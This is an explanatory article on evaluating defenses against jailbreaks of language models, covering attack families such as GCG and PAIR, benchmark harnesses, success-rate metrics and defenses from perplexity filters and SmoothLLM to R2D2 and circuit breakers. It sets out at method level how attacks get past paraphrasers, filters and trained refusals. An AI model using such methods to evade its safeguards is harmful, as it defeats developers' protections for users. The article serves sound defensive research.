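# Evaluating Jailbreak Defenses Against Fixed Attack Suites

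## What is being tested: defenses, attack suites and harnesses

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, including requests for malware, fraud schemes and weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce that content anyway. Some jailbreaks are role-play scripts that people wrote by hand and shared online, and others are strings of near-gibberish that an algorithm computed. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, follow earlier work in attributing models' vulnerability to jailbreaks to a tension between two aims of training, helpfulness and harmlessness. They add that a more capable model can also follow malicious instructions more effectively.

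A defense is anything a developer adds to a model, or trains into it, to make jailbreaks fail. Apart from training, a developer can block suspicious prompts, reword prompts before the model reads them, change how the model generates text, or revise or withhold the answer. Developers often use a guard model for blocking, which is a separate classifier or language model that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. A wrapper defense leaves the model's weights unchanged and only changes or checks its inputs and outputs, so a company can put one around a model it rents from somebody else. Any defense can also cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

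Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page, an e-mail or some other third-party text and so turns a model against its own user. (Usage varies. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, files jailbreaks under prompt injection, and Luo and Han go along with that. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, keep the two apart, since a jailbreaker works against the model's designer and an injector against the user.)

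### From a jailbreak to a percentage

To count jailbreaks, an evaluator needs a list of harmful goals, each of them a request that the model should refuse, and a judge: the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer fulfils the goal. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the attacker's task with exactly these parts:

find P ∈ T⋆ such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

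G is the harmful goal, P the prompt, LLM(P) the model's answer to it, and T⋆ the set of all sequences of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) of any length. The attacker can choose any P in T⋆, so the prompt need not resemble G, be grammatical or be short. Because the definition relies on the judge's verdict, any answer the judge wrongly accepts also counts as a jailbreak. When a defense D surrounds a model M, the attacker has to find a prompt that gets past both. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes this combined system as D∘M.

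The attack success rate, or ASR, is then a share:

ASR = (goals for which the judge returns True) ÷ (all goals in the test set)

JailbreakBench has 100 goals, so an attack that works on seven of them scores 7%. Some papers divide by the number of attempts instead of the number of goals, which can give a different figure from the same logs.

An ASR must also be reported with a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they can access and what resources they can use. NIST (2025), the United States' standards institute, likewise organizes its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For jailbreaks, the main division is between white-box attackers, who have the model's weights and can compute gradients through them, and black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and read the responses. The resource limit is mostly the query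 budget, the number of times an attack may call the target system for each harmful goal.

### What a suite contains

A fixed attack suite is a preset list of attacks, chosen without regard to the defense under test. Most suites draw on the same few families:

- Optimized suffixes. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses a model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that, when it follows the harmful request, makes the model likelier to begin with a yes.
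- Prompts rewritten by another model. In PAIR (prompt automatic iterative refinement) an attacker model revises the request in the light of the target's answers; TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) does this along several branches and drops the weak ones.
- Hand-written templates. These are ready-made scenarios or personas with a slot for the request, most of them collected from the internet.
- Random search. The algorithm alters a suffix at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to complying.

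The attacks vary widely in how many queries they need. Chao and colleagues recorded an average of about 256,000 queries for GCG and 34 for PAIR against Vicuna, an open-weight chat model from 2023.

### Why researchers built harnesses

A harness is shared code that runs attacks on models and defenses under common settings and scores the answers. Before 2024, most research groups used their own code and rules. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten earlier papers on automated attacks and counted at least nine distinct evaluation setups. One used AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and searched the answers for set phrases. Another used 50 of those requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. A third used 40 goals and human judges, and a fourth used 390 goals and a different language model as judge. The papers also seldom compared the same attacks, so nobody could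 say which attack was strongest.

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the number of tokens the target model may generate before scoring shifted the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% with the phrase-matching judges of earlier work. There was no standard for this number, so they fixed it at 512 in HarmBench, which they published with 510 harmful goals, 18 attack methods and results for 33 models and defenses. In a HarmBench run, the attack turns each goal into test prompts, the target model answers them, and a classifier labels the answers.

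JailbreakBench appeared the same year, with 100 goals, a leaderboard, five ready-made defenses and a public archive of the jailbreak texts that each attack had found. These two founding projects made opposite choices about what to hold fixed. Mazeika and colleagues concentrated on defenses trained into the model. They argued that wrapper defenses need attacks specific to each one, while a ready-made set of attacks can more easily establish how robust a trained model is. Chao and colleagues wanted to test wrappers, so they standardized the defenses and left the attack implementations open, expecting a good attack to look different for each defense. Both groups saw from the start that a fixed list of attacks has trouble with defenses it was not written for.

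The lists have grown since then. *PandaGuard* (2025) covers 19 attacks, 12 defenses and 49 models, and *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) covers 19 attacks and 29 defenses. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks and nine defenses on 11 models. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), Fang, Zheng and colleagues re-ran 30 published attacks on ten models. Suites assembled by hand go out of date while engineers are still adding to them, so the team had coding agents turn each attack paper into a working module, which took 28 minutes on average.

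Results are still hard to compare across papers. Luo and Han, who tested 19 attacks and 15 defenses, complained in 2026 of inconsistent definitions of ASR. Hong and colleagues propose treating every result as a property of the model, attack, defense, dataset and judge together, each with its settings. They write that "changing any element changes the security question." This is a sensible rule, and under it a report that defense X has an ASR of 2% is incomplete unless it also specifies the model, attack, dataset and judge, and the settings of all five.

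### Replayed, re-run and adaptive attacks

The attack matters most when judging a defense, particularly how closely it is tailored to that defense. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) shows this with a harmless example. The researchers tried to stop small language models from ever writing the word "purple", which a string search can detect without error. They first trained the models on thousands of questions that invite the word. An instruction-tuned version of Llama then avoided "purple" on every plain question in the test set, but its performance under attack depended on the kind of attack.

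A replayed attack is attack text found on an undefended model and submitted unchanged to the defended one. Kim and colleagues computed GCG suffixes that made the trained Llama say "purple" almost every time. They then defended Llama with a second model that paraphrases each prompt before Llama reads it, and submitted the same suffixes again. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0%, because the suffixes had worked only as exact strings and the paraphraser reworded them.

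In a re-run attack, the evaluator runs a published attack algorithm on the defended system without adapting it to the defense. Kim and colleagues tried this against a different defense, in which they trained Llama further to resist ten GCG suffixes. New suffixes computed on the earlier version of the model all failed, again an ASR of 0%. But when they ran GCG on the newly trained model itself, the suffix it found succeeded on 91.3% of the test questions. GCG needed a suffix of length 300 instead of 100, and 2,300 optimization steps instead of 500. This defense was trained into the model, which is the kind Mazeika and colleagues thought a ready-made battery could test. Their view holds if the battery re-runs its algorithms on each model, as HarmBench does with GCG on open models, but not if it reuses stored text.

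An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or modifies with knowledge of the specific defense it faces. GCG alone is poorly suited to attacking the paraphraser because it cannot compute gradients through a separate model behind an interface. Kim and colleagues found a way to word the prompt so that the suffix survived paraphrasing, which raised the ASR from 0% to 89.8%. The defense rested on the assumption that paraphrasing destroys suffixes, which held only when the attacker did not know about the paraphraser.

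The literature uses these terms inconsistently, so a reader has to check what the experimenters did. Chao and colleagues call replayed attacks "transfer attacks", a term that elsewhere means text carried over from one model to another. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the same procedure "static" evaluation. "Adaptive" is more ambiguous. *EvoDefense* (2026) first reports replayed attacks, with ASRs on one Qwen model falling from between 39.7% and 59.1% to at most 8.1%. It then reports an "adaptive" test, which ran AutoDAN-Turbo, a published algorithm, on the defended model. By the definitions above, that is a re-run attack, as is the GCG run on the retrained Llama, which Kim and colleagues also label adaptive. The confusion is understandable, because PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo do adjust their prompts to the answers they get. But they do so by rules set before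 the defense existed, and nobody has asked what this defense assumes and how to violate it. Nasr and colleagues likewise count stored prompt sets and unmodified generic algorithms as two separate shortcuts, neither of them adaptive and neither sufficient.

### Why a suite score is a lower bound

Suppose that a threat model allows some very large set of attacks A, and that a suite S contains a few of them. For any defended system,

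highest ASR among attacks in S ≤ highest ASR among attacks in A

The strongest attacker can use any attack in the suite, and so does at least as well as the best one. Adding an attack can raise the suite's highest success rate or leave it unchanged, but no suite result, however low, puts an upper limit on the strongest attacker's success rate. Even if every attack in the suite fails, the worst-case success rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

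Chao and colleagues' figures for Llama-2, an undefended model from 2023, show how much the highest ASR can rise when one attack is added. PAIR succeeded on 0% of the goals, a popular hand-written template on 0% and GCG on 3%, so an evaluator who ran only these three would have reported a highest ASR of 3%. The fourth attack, random search starting from a carefully tuned template, succeeded on 90% of the goals against the same model.

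They produced their table of defenses entirely by replaying stored attacks from undefended models, which they write "can only provide a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate". They describe replay as possibly the simplest type of evaluation. The best performer in the table was Erase-and-Check, a wrapper that deletes parts of a prompt and has a guard model check what is left. On Vicuna, the four replayed attacks succeeded against it 0%, 1%, 17% and 24% of the time, so an attacker can succeed on at least 24% of the goals. Kim and colleagues measure the share of attacks that a defense stops, so they state the same inequality as an upper bound. The defense's real strength is at most the share it stops for any one attack.

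The bound holds only if the suite's attacks lie within the threat model and the goals, judge and defended system are the same on both sides. A GCG run that needed the model's weights, for example, is not direct evidence about an attacker who has only a chat window. The bound also applies to success as the judge scores it, so a judge that counts harmless answers as successes can push the measured bound above the true one.

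An upper bound would take an argument that covers every prompt the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of. Cryptographers work this way, defining security against all attackers with a given amount of computing power. Jailbreak researchers generally have to search for the strongest attack, and the result depends on how hard they look. Nasr and colleagues searched hard for attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, though the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. Those original figures may all have been accurate for the attacks that the defenders ran.

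## Representing prompts, filters and smoothing in the harness

To test a wrapper defense, a harness has to package the wrapper and the model as one system that takes a prompt and returns text, so that attack code can treat it like any other model. Hong and colleagues write this system as D∘M and treat an undefended model as the case where D is empty, so defended and undefended runs use the same code.

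Chao and colleagues package a defense and its target model as a single object. The evaluator loads the model, passes it to one of the harness's five ready-made wrappers, and gets an object with a `query` method, which takes a prompt and returns a response. The bare model also has a `query` method, so a script written for it also runs on the defended version. The caller receives only the response, so if it is a refusal, nobody can tell from the text whether it came from a filter or from the model.

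Luo and Han keep that information in CASCADE. A configuration file lists the attack, the defenses and the target model, and the harness links them into a chain of nodes. The nodes pass along a shared record of the prompt, the response, the rejection status and the evaluation result. A node that rewords prompts overwrites the prompt entry, a filter sets the rejection status, the target model fills in the response, and a judge scores the final output. The design suits their purpose of testing combinations. Any filter at a given stage can reject the prompt, while steps that modify the prompt run one after another in a stated order.

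The evaluator re-runs an attack such as PAIR if the harness sends the attack's trial prompts to the defended system D∘M, and replays it if the harness sends them to M alone and submits only the finished prompt to D∘M. Hong and colleagues send the whole search through the defended system. The defense object in JailbreakBench would allow that too, except for attacks such as GCG that need gradients.

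### Safety prompts and optimized suffixes

The wrappers that need the least compute per request only add text to the prompt. Self-reminder puts the user's message inside a template that tells the model to answer responsibly. In-context defense adds examples of harmful requests followed by refusals, expecting the model to continue the pattern. Robust prompt optimization (RPO) adds an optimized suffix. The defender starts from harmful requests that already contain jailbreak text, uses the model's gradients to change the suffix one token at a time, and keeps the changes that make a refusal more likely. The method is much like GCG, but with the opposite aim. The search runs once, in advance, and the wrapper then only appends the finished suffix.

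These wrappers all rely on the model giving the defender's text more weight than the attacker's. Nothing enforces this, because the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. RPO also relies on real attacks resembling the ones used in the search, and on the suffix working on the model it protects.

Harnesses differ even on defenses that are strings and so easy to copy. RPO, for example, is a fixed string in one harness and a search procedure in another. Luo and Han take the RPO suffix from its inventors' code repository and attach it to every model they test. Hong and colleagues list RPO as a defense that needs access to the model's weights, with settings for a new suffix search. Those settings name the Llama 2 chat template, although none of the five open-weight models in their experiment is a Llama 2. In their runs, RPO raised the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, and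 it is hard to know how much of that increase was due to RPO and how much to the template.

Luo and Han's version of in-context defense uses ten refusal examples, while the original used one or two. They found that applying the examples before the reminder cut attack success by 30.5% on average, compared with 21.9% in the reverse order.

Even a baseline labelled "no defense" can contain a safety prompt. Meta originally recommended a system prompt for Llama 2 that tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Chao and colleagues run Llama 2 with that prompt. Luo and Han run the same 7-billion-parameter chat model without it, because Meta later withdrew the recommendation. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different "undefended" systems, so a wrapper's improvement is measured against a different baseline in each case.

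### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that look unlike natural text. A language model, which need not be the target, goes through the prompt's tokens x₁ to xₙ and gives each one a probability in the light of those before it. The filter then computes

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

and rejects the prompt if PPL(x) exceeds a threshold T. Ordinary prose scores low because each word is fairly predictable, and a GCG suffix scores high because hardly any of it is. The assumption is that attacks are improbable text and legitimate prompts are not. That fits computed suffixes and little else, and Chao and colleagues indeed found their filter effective only against GCG.

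To set T, the defender collects prompts that contain no attack, scores them all, and places the threshold at or just above the highest score, so that no prompt in the sample is blocked. A defender who accepts some false alarms may choose the 99th percentile instead, which blocks 1% of the sample. T depends on what the sample contained. If it was all well-written English questions, the filter will probably block a lot of source code, chemical notation and misspelled text. T is also specific to one scoring model, since another model would give the same prompts different probabilities. Chao and colleagues and Luo and Han both score with Llama-2-7B, but their filters are still different if their thresholds differ.

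Averaging over the whole prompt can also hide a short suffix. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with an average loss (the negative log-probability in the formula) of 3, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with an average loss of 9. The overall average is 4.2, which gives a perplexity of about 67. The ordinary tokens alone would have a perplexity of about 20, which may be too close to 67 for a threshold to separate the two reliably. Ten tokens from inside the gibberish would have a perplexity of about 8,100, so Luo and Han also test a windowed version that scores ten tokens at a time. This version needs its own threshold, because a long harmless prompt contains many windows and at least one is likely to contain unusual text.

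### Guard models on input and output

An input guard labels the prompt before the target model runs. If the label is "unsafe", the harness returns a refusal and can skip the target model. An output guard runs after generation and labels the prompt and answer together. Some models, such as WildGuard, can do either job. In both cases, the harness fills in a template, sends it to the guard and parses the output. The template that Chao and colleagues use for Llama Guard, for example, specifies "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and the violated categories on the second. Other guards return a score, so the evaluator has to choose a cut-off.

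An input guard must recognize a harmful request in any disguised form that the target model can still understand. This is hard for a small classifier in front of a large model, and the guards that Luo and Han tested on input range from 86 million to 20 billion parameters. An output guard doesn't need to recognize the disguised request, but it may miss a harmful answer written in code words or an encoding.

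Guards also enforce a written policy, and the policy may not match the test set. Chao and colleagues' template for Llama Guard lists seven forbidden kinds of content: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and misinformation. The harmful goals in JailbreakBench fall into ten categories with ten goals each, and two of them, tailored expert advice and government decision-making, have no counterpart in that list. A guard could apply the template faultlessly and let most of those 20 goals through. (The opposite problem, an output guard that uses the same criterion as the judge, distorts the scoring. Chao and colleagues bar submitted defenses from using their judge.)

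### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check puts a guard model to more systematic use. In its simplest form the wrapper

1. checks the full prompt,
2. deletes the last token and checks again, and so on until it has deleted d tokens,
3. blocks the prompt if the guard labels any of these versions unsafe.

Chao and colleagues set d to 20, with Llama Guard as the checker. In the simplest form that makes 21 checks for each prompt.

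Unusually, the defense comes with a proof. If an attacker appends a suffix of at most 20 tokens to a harmful goal G, one of the 21 versions is exactly G. So if the guard flags G on its own, the wrapper blocks the attacked prompt, whatever the suffix. The proof holds only for this narrow threat model, which excludes longer suffixes, text in front of the request, and any rewording of the request. It also does not cover goals that the guard misses in plain form.

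The wrapper can cover more attacks by trying more deletions, but this requires more checks. For a 100-token prompt, deleting every contiguous block of up to 20 tokens takes 1,811 checks. Deleting every combination of up to 20 tokens takes more than 10²⁰, which is too many to run. Extra checks can also cause more harmless prompts to be rejected, since a prompt has to pass all of them. For example, a programmer's question "How do I kill a Python process?" can be shortened to "How do I kill", which the filter might flag.

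### SmoothLLM: copy, perturb, answer, vote

SmoothLLM rests on an observation about optimized suffixes. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, took suffixes that GCG had computed and changed some of their characters at random. Changing 10% of the characters was enough, for some kinds of change, to bring the attack success rate below 1%. The suffixes worked only if nearly every character stayed in place. The wrapper makes use of this in four steps:

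1. Copy the prompt N times.
2. In each copy, alter q% of the characters at random. The alteration can be a swap (new characters in place of old ones), an insertion, or a patch (a run of consecutive characters replaced together).
3. Have the target model answer every copy, and have an inner judge label each answer 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if not.
4. If the share of 1s is greater than a margin γ, normally one half, return a randomly chosen answer with the label 1. Otherwise return one with the label 0.

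The wrapper alters the whole prompt because it cannot detect whether there is a suffix or where it begins. If a prompt has 200 characters and half of them are the suffix, a q of 10% changes 20 characters, about ten of them in the suffix.

In step 4, the majority decides which answer the user gets, so if most copies were jailbroken, the user gets a jailbroken answer. A defense that refused whenever any copy looked harmful would be much stricter, but would presumably refuse more harmless prompts.

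#### The vote with 11 copies

Let p be the probability that a single altered copy produces a jailbroken answer, and let N be 11. For a given prompt the wrapper alters each copy independently, so the number of jailbroken copies follows a binomial distribution, and a majority means six or more:

P(majority) = Σ C(11, t) · pᵗ · (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵗ, for t from 6 to 11

For p = 0.3 the chance of exactly six jailbroken copies is 5.7%, of seven 1.7%, and of eight or more 0.4%, which add up to 7.8%. Other values of p give:

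| Chance that one copy is jailbroken | Chance that the majority is jailbroken |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 92% |
| 90% | 99.97% |

Voting pushes an attack's chance of success away from one half, so an attack that works on 30% of altered copies nearly always fails and one that works on 70% nearly always succeeds. Voting therefore defends better than answering a single altered copy against brittle suffixes, but worse against attacks that survive the alterations. Role-play scripts and other readable prompts are likely to survive, since a model can still read a paragraph with a few typing errors. When Chao and colleagues replayed stored attacks on Vicuna, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 4%, but cut that of a hand-written template only from 90% to 73%.

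Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for the brittle case. They call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. If α is the probability that an altered copy does not jailbreak the model, the defense succeeds with probability

DSP = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N

The same calculation gives the defense's probability of success, which is 92.2% with N = 11 and α = 0.7. For swaps, α depends on how many of the altered characters land in the suffix, so it can be calculated by counting. SmoothLLM presents k-instability as a simplifying assumption that its measurements support. However, the assumption is about suffixes, and the guarantee does not apply where the assumption fails.

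The arithmetic depends on details that are easy to get wrong, such as how the harness treats ties. Chao and colleagues use ten copies, so a vote can end five to five. Under Robey and colleagues' definition, a tie counts as not jailbroken, and at p = 0.3 the attacker wins 4.7% of the votes. If a programmer wrote "at least half" instead of "more than half", the attacker would win 15%.

The probability p also applies to a single prompt, so its average over a test set doesn't determine how much voting helps. Suppose that 30% of the altered copies across a test set are jailbroken. Voting lowers the success rate to 7.8% if every prompt has a p of 0.3, but leaves it at 30% if three prompts in ten always work and the other seven never do.

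The inner judge matters at least as much, since the calculation so far has assumed that it makes no mistakes. The harness of Chao and colleagues uses Llama Guard, a model from 2023. In their comparison with human annotators' labels, Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the harmless ones. If those error rates carried over to the vote, with 11 copies and p = 0.3, Llama Guard would flag each answer with a probability of about 18%, so a majority of flags would almost never occur. The wrapper would nearly always return an unflagged answer, and 22% of the unflagged answers would be jailbroken (0.3 × 0.609 ÷ 0.82). About 23% of the final answers would be harmful, three times the 7.8% expected with a perfect judge.

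The result also varies from run to run. Hong and colleagues tested SmoothLLM three times on the same 100 prompts, with Qwen3-8B as the target, and got an average attack success rate of 60.7% ± 4.2 points.

### Where the harness version departs from the defense

Two harnesses can list the same defense and run different things. The table sets out the settings that three of them use:

| | Chao and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Luo and Han |
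|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 10 copies, 10% of characters swapped | 10 copies, 10% of characters altered | 10% alteration by random insertion, other settings at their defaults |
| Perplexity filter | Scores the prompt with Llama-2-7B | Scores five candidate answers with the target model | Scores the prompt with Llama-2-7B, whole or in windows |
| RPO | Not included | Suffix search with a Llama 2 template | Suffix published by its inventors |
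| Llama 2 without a wrapper | Has a safety system prompt | Not tested | Has no safety system prompt |

Some of these differences are just default settings, but the perplexity filter in PromptSecurity, the harness of Hong and colleagues, is a different defense. It generates five candidate answers with the target model, computes the average loss of each, and returns the one with the lowest loss if that loss is 0.5 or less. Otherwise it returns a refusal. An average loss of 0.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.65, so an answer passes only if it is highly predictable to the model. Hong and colleagues state that the filter in the paper they cite instead screens prompts with a separate scoring model. It isn't clear why their version should stop jailbreaks, since a fluent harmful answer can be as predictable as a fluent harmless one, and a poor result for it is not evidence against perplexity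 filters on prompts.

Their input filter departs even further from what its name suggests. It first runs the prompt through a refusal detector, which looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and returns 1 if it finds none. When the detector returns 1, the filter replaces the entire prompt with "[REDACTED]". Ordinary questions rarely contain a refusal phrase, so the filter erases most of them, along with most attacks. It redacts individual words, "bomb" and "kill", only in prompts that contain one of the detector's terms, which include "illegal" and "is not".

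The matching output filter uses the same detector and replaces any answer that doesn't look like a refusal with a refusal. These filters achieve low attack success rates, but they also make the model close to useless. Behind the input filter, the accuracy of six hosted models on multiple-choice questions fell from 89% to about 20%. Hong and colleagues call the input filter a deliberately conservative baseline and explain the detector's behaviour in an appendix. A reader who saw only the filter's name and attack success rate would badly misjudge input filtering.

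#### What a single-prompt harness leaves out

A `query` method that takes one prompt has no place for earlier turns of a conversation. PromptSecurity supports only single-turn interactions, and Luo and Han restrict their threat model in the same way. The harness therefore underrates a defense that detects gradual escalation, since the defense has no earlier turns to examine. The test also leaves out attacks that spread a request over several harmless-looking turns, which makes a filter that checks each message by itself look better than it is.

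A harness also leaves out account-level enforcement. Companies that run chatbots can react to a user's record as well as to the current prompt. Luo and Han cite Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which may apply stricter filters to accounts it has flagged for repeated violations. An attack that needs thousands of failed attempts for each goal would be conspicuous on a real account, but a harness treats every query as if it came from a new user, so the attacker can continue until the budget runs out. For such attacks, the measured success rate probably understates the deployed product's protection. Account-level enforcement doesn't help much against an attack that works on the first or second attempt, or against someone with many accounts.

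A harness that scores only text can also overlook harm done through tools. If a model can send e-mails or run code, an output guard may block the final answer after the model has already taken a harmful action, which the guard cannot undo. The harness would still record a success for the defense.

With hosted models, the evaluator may not know what the undefended system contains, because the provider's own filters sit behind the interface and can change without notice. In pilot runs by Luo and Han, attacks on the strongest proprietary models had a success rate of nearly zero before any wrapper was added, which is partly why they did most of their testing on weaker models. For a hosted model, M in D∘M means the provider's model together with whatever the provider has put around it at the time of the test.

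### What to record

Hong and colleagues store the prompts, answers, component settings, query counts and timestamps of every run, which is a good start. To rebuild the defense itself, another team would need the following:

- The target model's exact version, where and when it ran, its chat template, the full text of its system prompt, and the generation settings (temperature, maximum answer length, whether reasoning was on).
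- The order of the components, what text each one receives, and the rule for combining them, for example that any one guard can reject.
- Every string that the defense adds, in full, with its position in the prompt. For a computed suffix, also the model, chat template, attacks and number of steps used in the search.
- For each guard model, its version, the complete policy template, the labels that lead to a rejection, any cut-off score, and what the harness does with a reply that it cannot parse.
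- For a perplexity filter, the scoring model, whether it scores the prompt or the answer, the window length, the threshold, and the sample of harmless prompts behind that threshold.
- For erase-and-check, which tokens the wrapper may delete, the maximum number, and the checker.
- For SmoothLLM, the number of copies, the kind and percentage of alteration, the set of replacement characters, the margin, the treatment of ties, the inner judge, the random seed and the number of repeated runs.
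- The exact text that the user gets when the defense blocks something. A judge that searches for set phrases may misread an unusual refusal, and attacks such as PAIR use the text as feedback.
- Whether the attack's trial prompts went through the defense or only the finished ones did.
- Features of the real product that the harness omits, including conversation history, account-level enforcement and controls on tools.
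- The version of the code, every known departure from the paper that proposed the defense, and a few complete traces of harmless prompts with the text before and after each component. A second team can run the same prompts and see at which step the two versions part ways.

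## Representing an adversarially trained model in the harness

Some defenses consist of training, so the harness has no wrapper to run. The evaluator loads the defended model like any other, and attack code can query it or, if the weights are open, compute gradients through it. Mazeika and colleagues list R2D2, a defense they trained, in the same results table as Llama 2 and GPT-4.

The difficulty is finding something to compare it with. An evaluator can remove a wrapper and test the bare model, but a trained defense and its model are one set of weights. The undefended version exists only if somebody kept it or trains it. This base-model control should have the same starting weights, ordinary training data, chat template and system prompt as the defended model, and lack only the defensive training. For each attack, the defense's effect is then

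ASR(control) − ASR(defended model)

Another model of similar size is not a suitable baseline, because models differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests even before anyone adds a defense. When Mazeika and colleagues submitted the harmful test goals without any attack, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 0.6% of them, Mistral 7B Instruct with 45.9% and Zephyr 7B with 67.8%. If a developer fine-tuned Llama 2 and used Zephyr as the baseline, the comparison would show an improvement of about 67 percentage points even if the fine-tuning had no effect.

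### R2D2: attacking the model while training it

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) is a form of adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to resist those attacks. R2D2 uses the GCG attack, which takes about 20 minutes on one A100, a data-center graphics processor, to produce a single attack string for a 7-billion-parameter model. Generating strings from scratch at every training step would be too slow, so Mazeika and colleagues keep a pool of 180 strings throughout the run and improve them a little at a time.

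Each entry in the pool pairs an attack prompt xᵢ with a target tᵢ, the opening of a compliant answer. Write f(t | x) for the probability that the model, with its current weights, gives to the text t after reading x. GCG changes xᵢ so as to lower

L_GCG = −log f(tᵢ | xᵢ)

which falls as the compliant opening becomes more likely. At each of 500 training steps, the program

1. draws eight entries from the pool at random,
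2. runs five steps of GCG on each of them against the current model,
3. adjusts the model's weights to lower the sum of three losses.

The away loss opposes GCG directly:

L_away = −log(1 − f(tᵢ | xᵢ))

With natural logarithms it is 2.3 when the model has a 90% chance of producing the compliant opening and 0.1 when the chance is 10%, so it pushes hard only while the attack is working. The away loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead. The toward loss does, by making one fixed refusal more likely:

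L_toward = −log f(t_refusal | xᵢ)

A model trained on these two losses alone could learn to refuse everything. The program therefore adds the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations. For a prompt u with the answer y, this is

L_SFT = −log f(y | u)

usually averaged over the tokens of y. The total is L_away + L_toward + L_SFT. Every 50 steps the program also resets 20% of the pool, so that GCG has to find new strings as well as refine old ones.

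GCG makes 4,000 of these small updates over the run, about 22 for each place in the pool. Computing 4,000 strings from scratch would take about 1,330 hours on one A100. The actual run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

Developers can also train on a static set, in which the xᵢ never change. They collect attack prompts once and fine-tune the model to refuse them, without generating new attacks as its weights change. Mazeika and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment of this kind by Jain and colleagues, which had negative results. The Llama that Kim and colleagues trained on ten GCG suffixes is another example. It resisted old suffixes but not ones found by a new search. Ge and colleagues took an intermediate approach, generating new attack prompts four times during training.

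#### The 2024 results

Mazeika and colleagues reported an ASR of 5.9% for GCG on R2D2, against 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been among the most resistant open models. (Their full table, which covers all text goals, gives 5.5% and 32.5%.) R2D2's result was the best against GCG among trained defenses at the time. But Llama 2 is a different model with its own safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of R2D2's training.

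Zephyr 7B is a closer match to R2D2, since both start from the Mistral 7B base model and use the same fine-tuning code. GCG succeeded on 69.4% of the test goals against Zephyr and 6.3% against R2D2. Zephyr also had a further stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, called direct preference optimization (DPO), which R2D2 did not have. Mazeika and colleagues note that this makes the comparison inexact. Zephyr's developers aimed for helpfulness and did not train it to avoid harmful output, so DPO may account for part of the gap. A clean control would repeat the R2D2 run with the away and toward losses switched off.

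Success rates fell much less for attacks unlike GCG. PAIR's fell from 59.1% on Zephyr to 47.8% on R2D2, and TAP's from 67.8% to 61.9%. The rate for stochastic few-shot, in which an attacker model writes new prompts after seeing examples of promising ones, fell from 63.7% to 43.1%. One plausible reason is that the away loss penalizes particular compliant openings, which GCG needs but PAIR does not.

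On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, R2D2 scored 6.0, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scored 6.5, and Zephyr scored 7.34. The defense therefore appears to lower the score by 1.34 points with Zephyr as the baseline, compared with 0.5 points with Mistral.

### Circuit breakers: changing the internal representations

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use no attack strings in training. They instead modify the model's representations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They argue that the representation behind a harmful answer is the same whichever attack elicited it, so a developer can disrupt it without knowing the attack.

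The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers, which an uncensored model wrote. For models that already refuse well, the team removed the requests and kept the answers, because otherwise the model's refusal would come first and the harmful representation would never appear. The retain set contains text that the model should go on handling as before, including UltraChat and harmless questions that merely look harmful. Let r₀(x) be the original model's representation of a text x and r(x) that of the model in training. The two losses are

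L_reroute = max(0, cos(r₀(x), r(x))), for x from the circuit breaker set

L_retain = ‖r₀(x) − r(x)‖, for x from the retain set

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The rerouting loss thus turns the harmful representation until it is at right angles to the original, and then stops pushing. The retain loss is the distance between the old and new representations of ordinary text, and keeps them close. At step t of T, the program minimizes

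L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain

where α is a constant that sets the overall strength. All the weight is on rerouting at the start, and the two losses have equal weight by the end. The team applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained small added weight matrices, known as LoRA adapters, in layers 0 to 20. The run took 150 steps and 20 minutes on one A100.

A model with circuit breakers may start on a harmful answer and then switch to incoherent text. A harness that judges responses by searching for refusal phrases would find none and count the response as a jailbreak. Zou and colleagues scored attacks with HarmBench's classifier and checked its labels by hand.

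They reported the following success rates, in percent, for models based on Mistral 7B:

| Attack | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | The same model with circuit breakers | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
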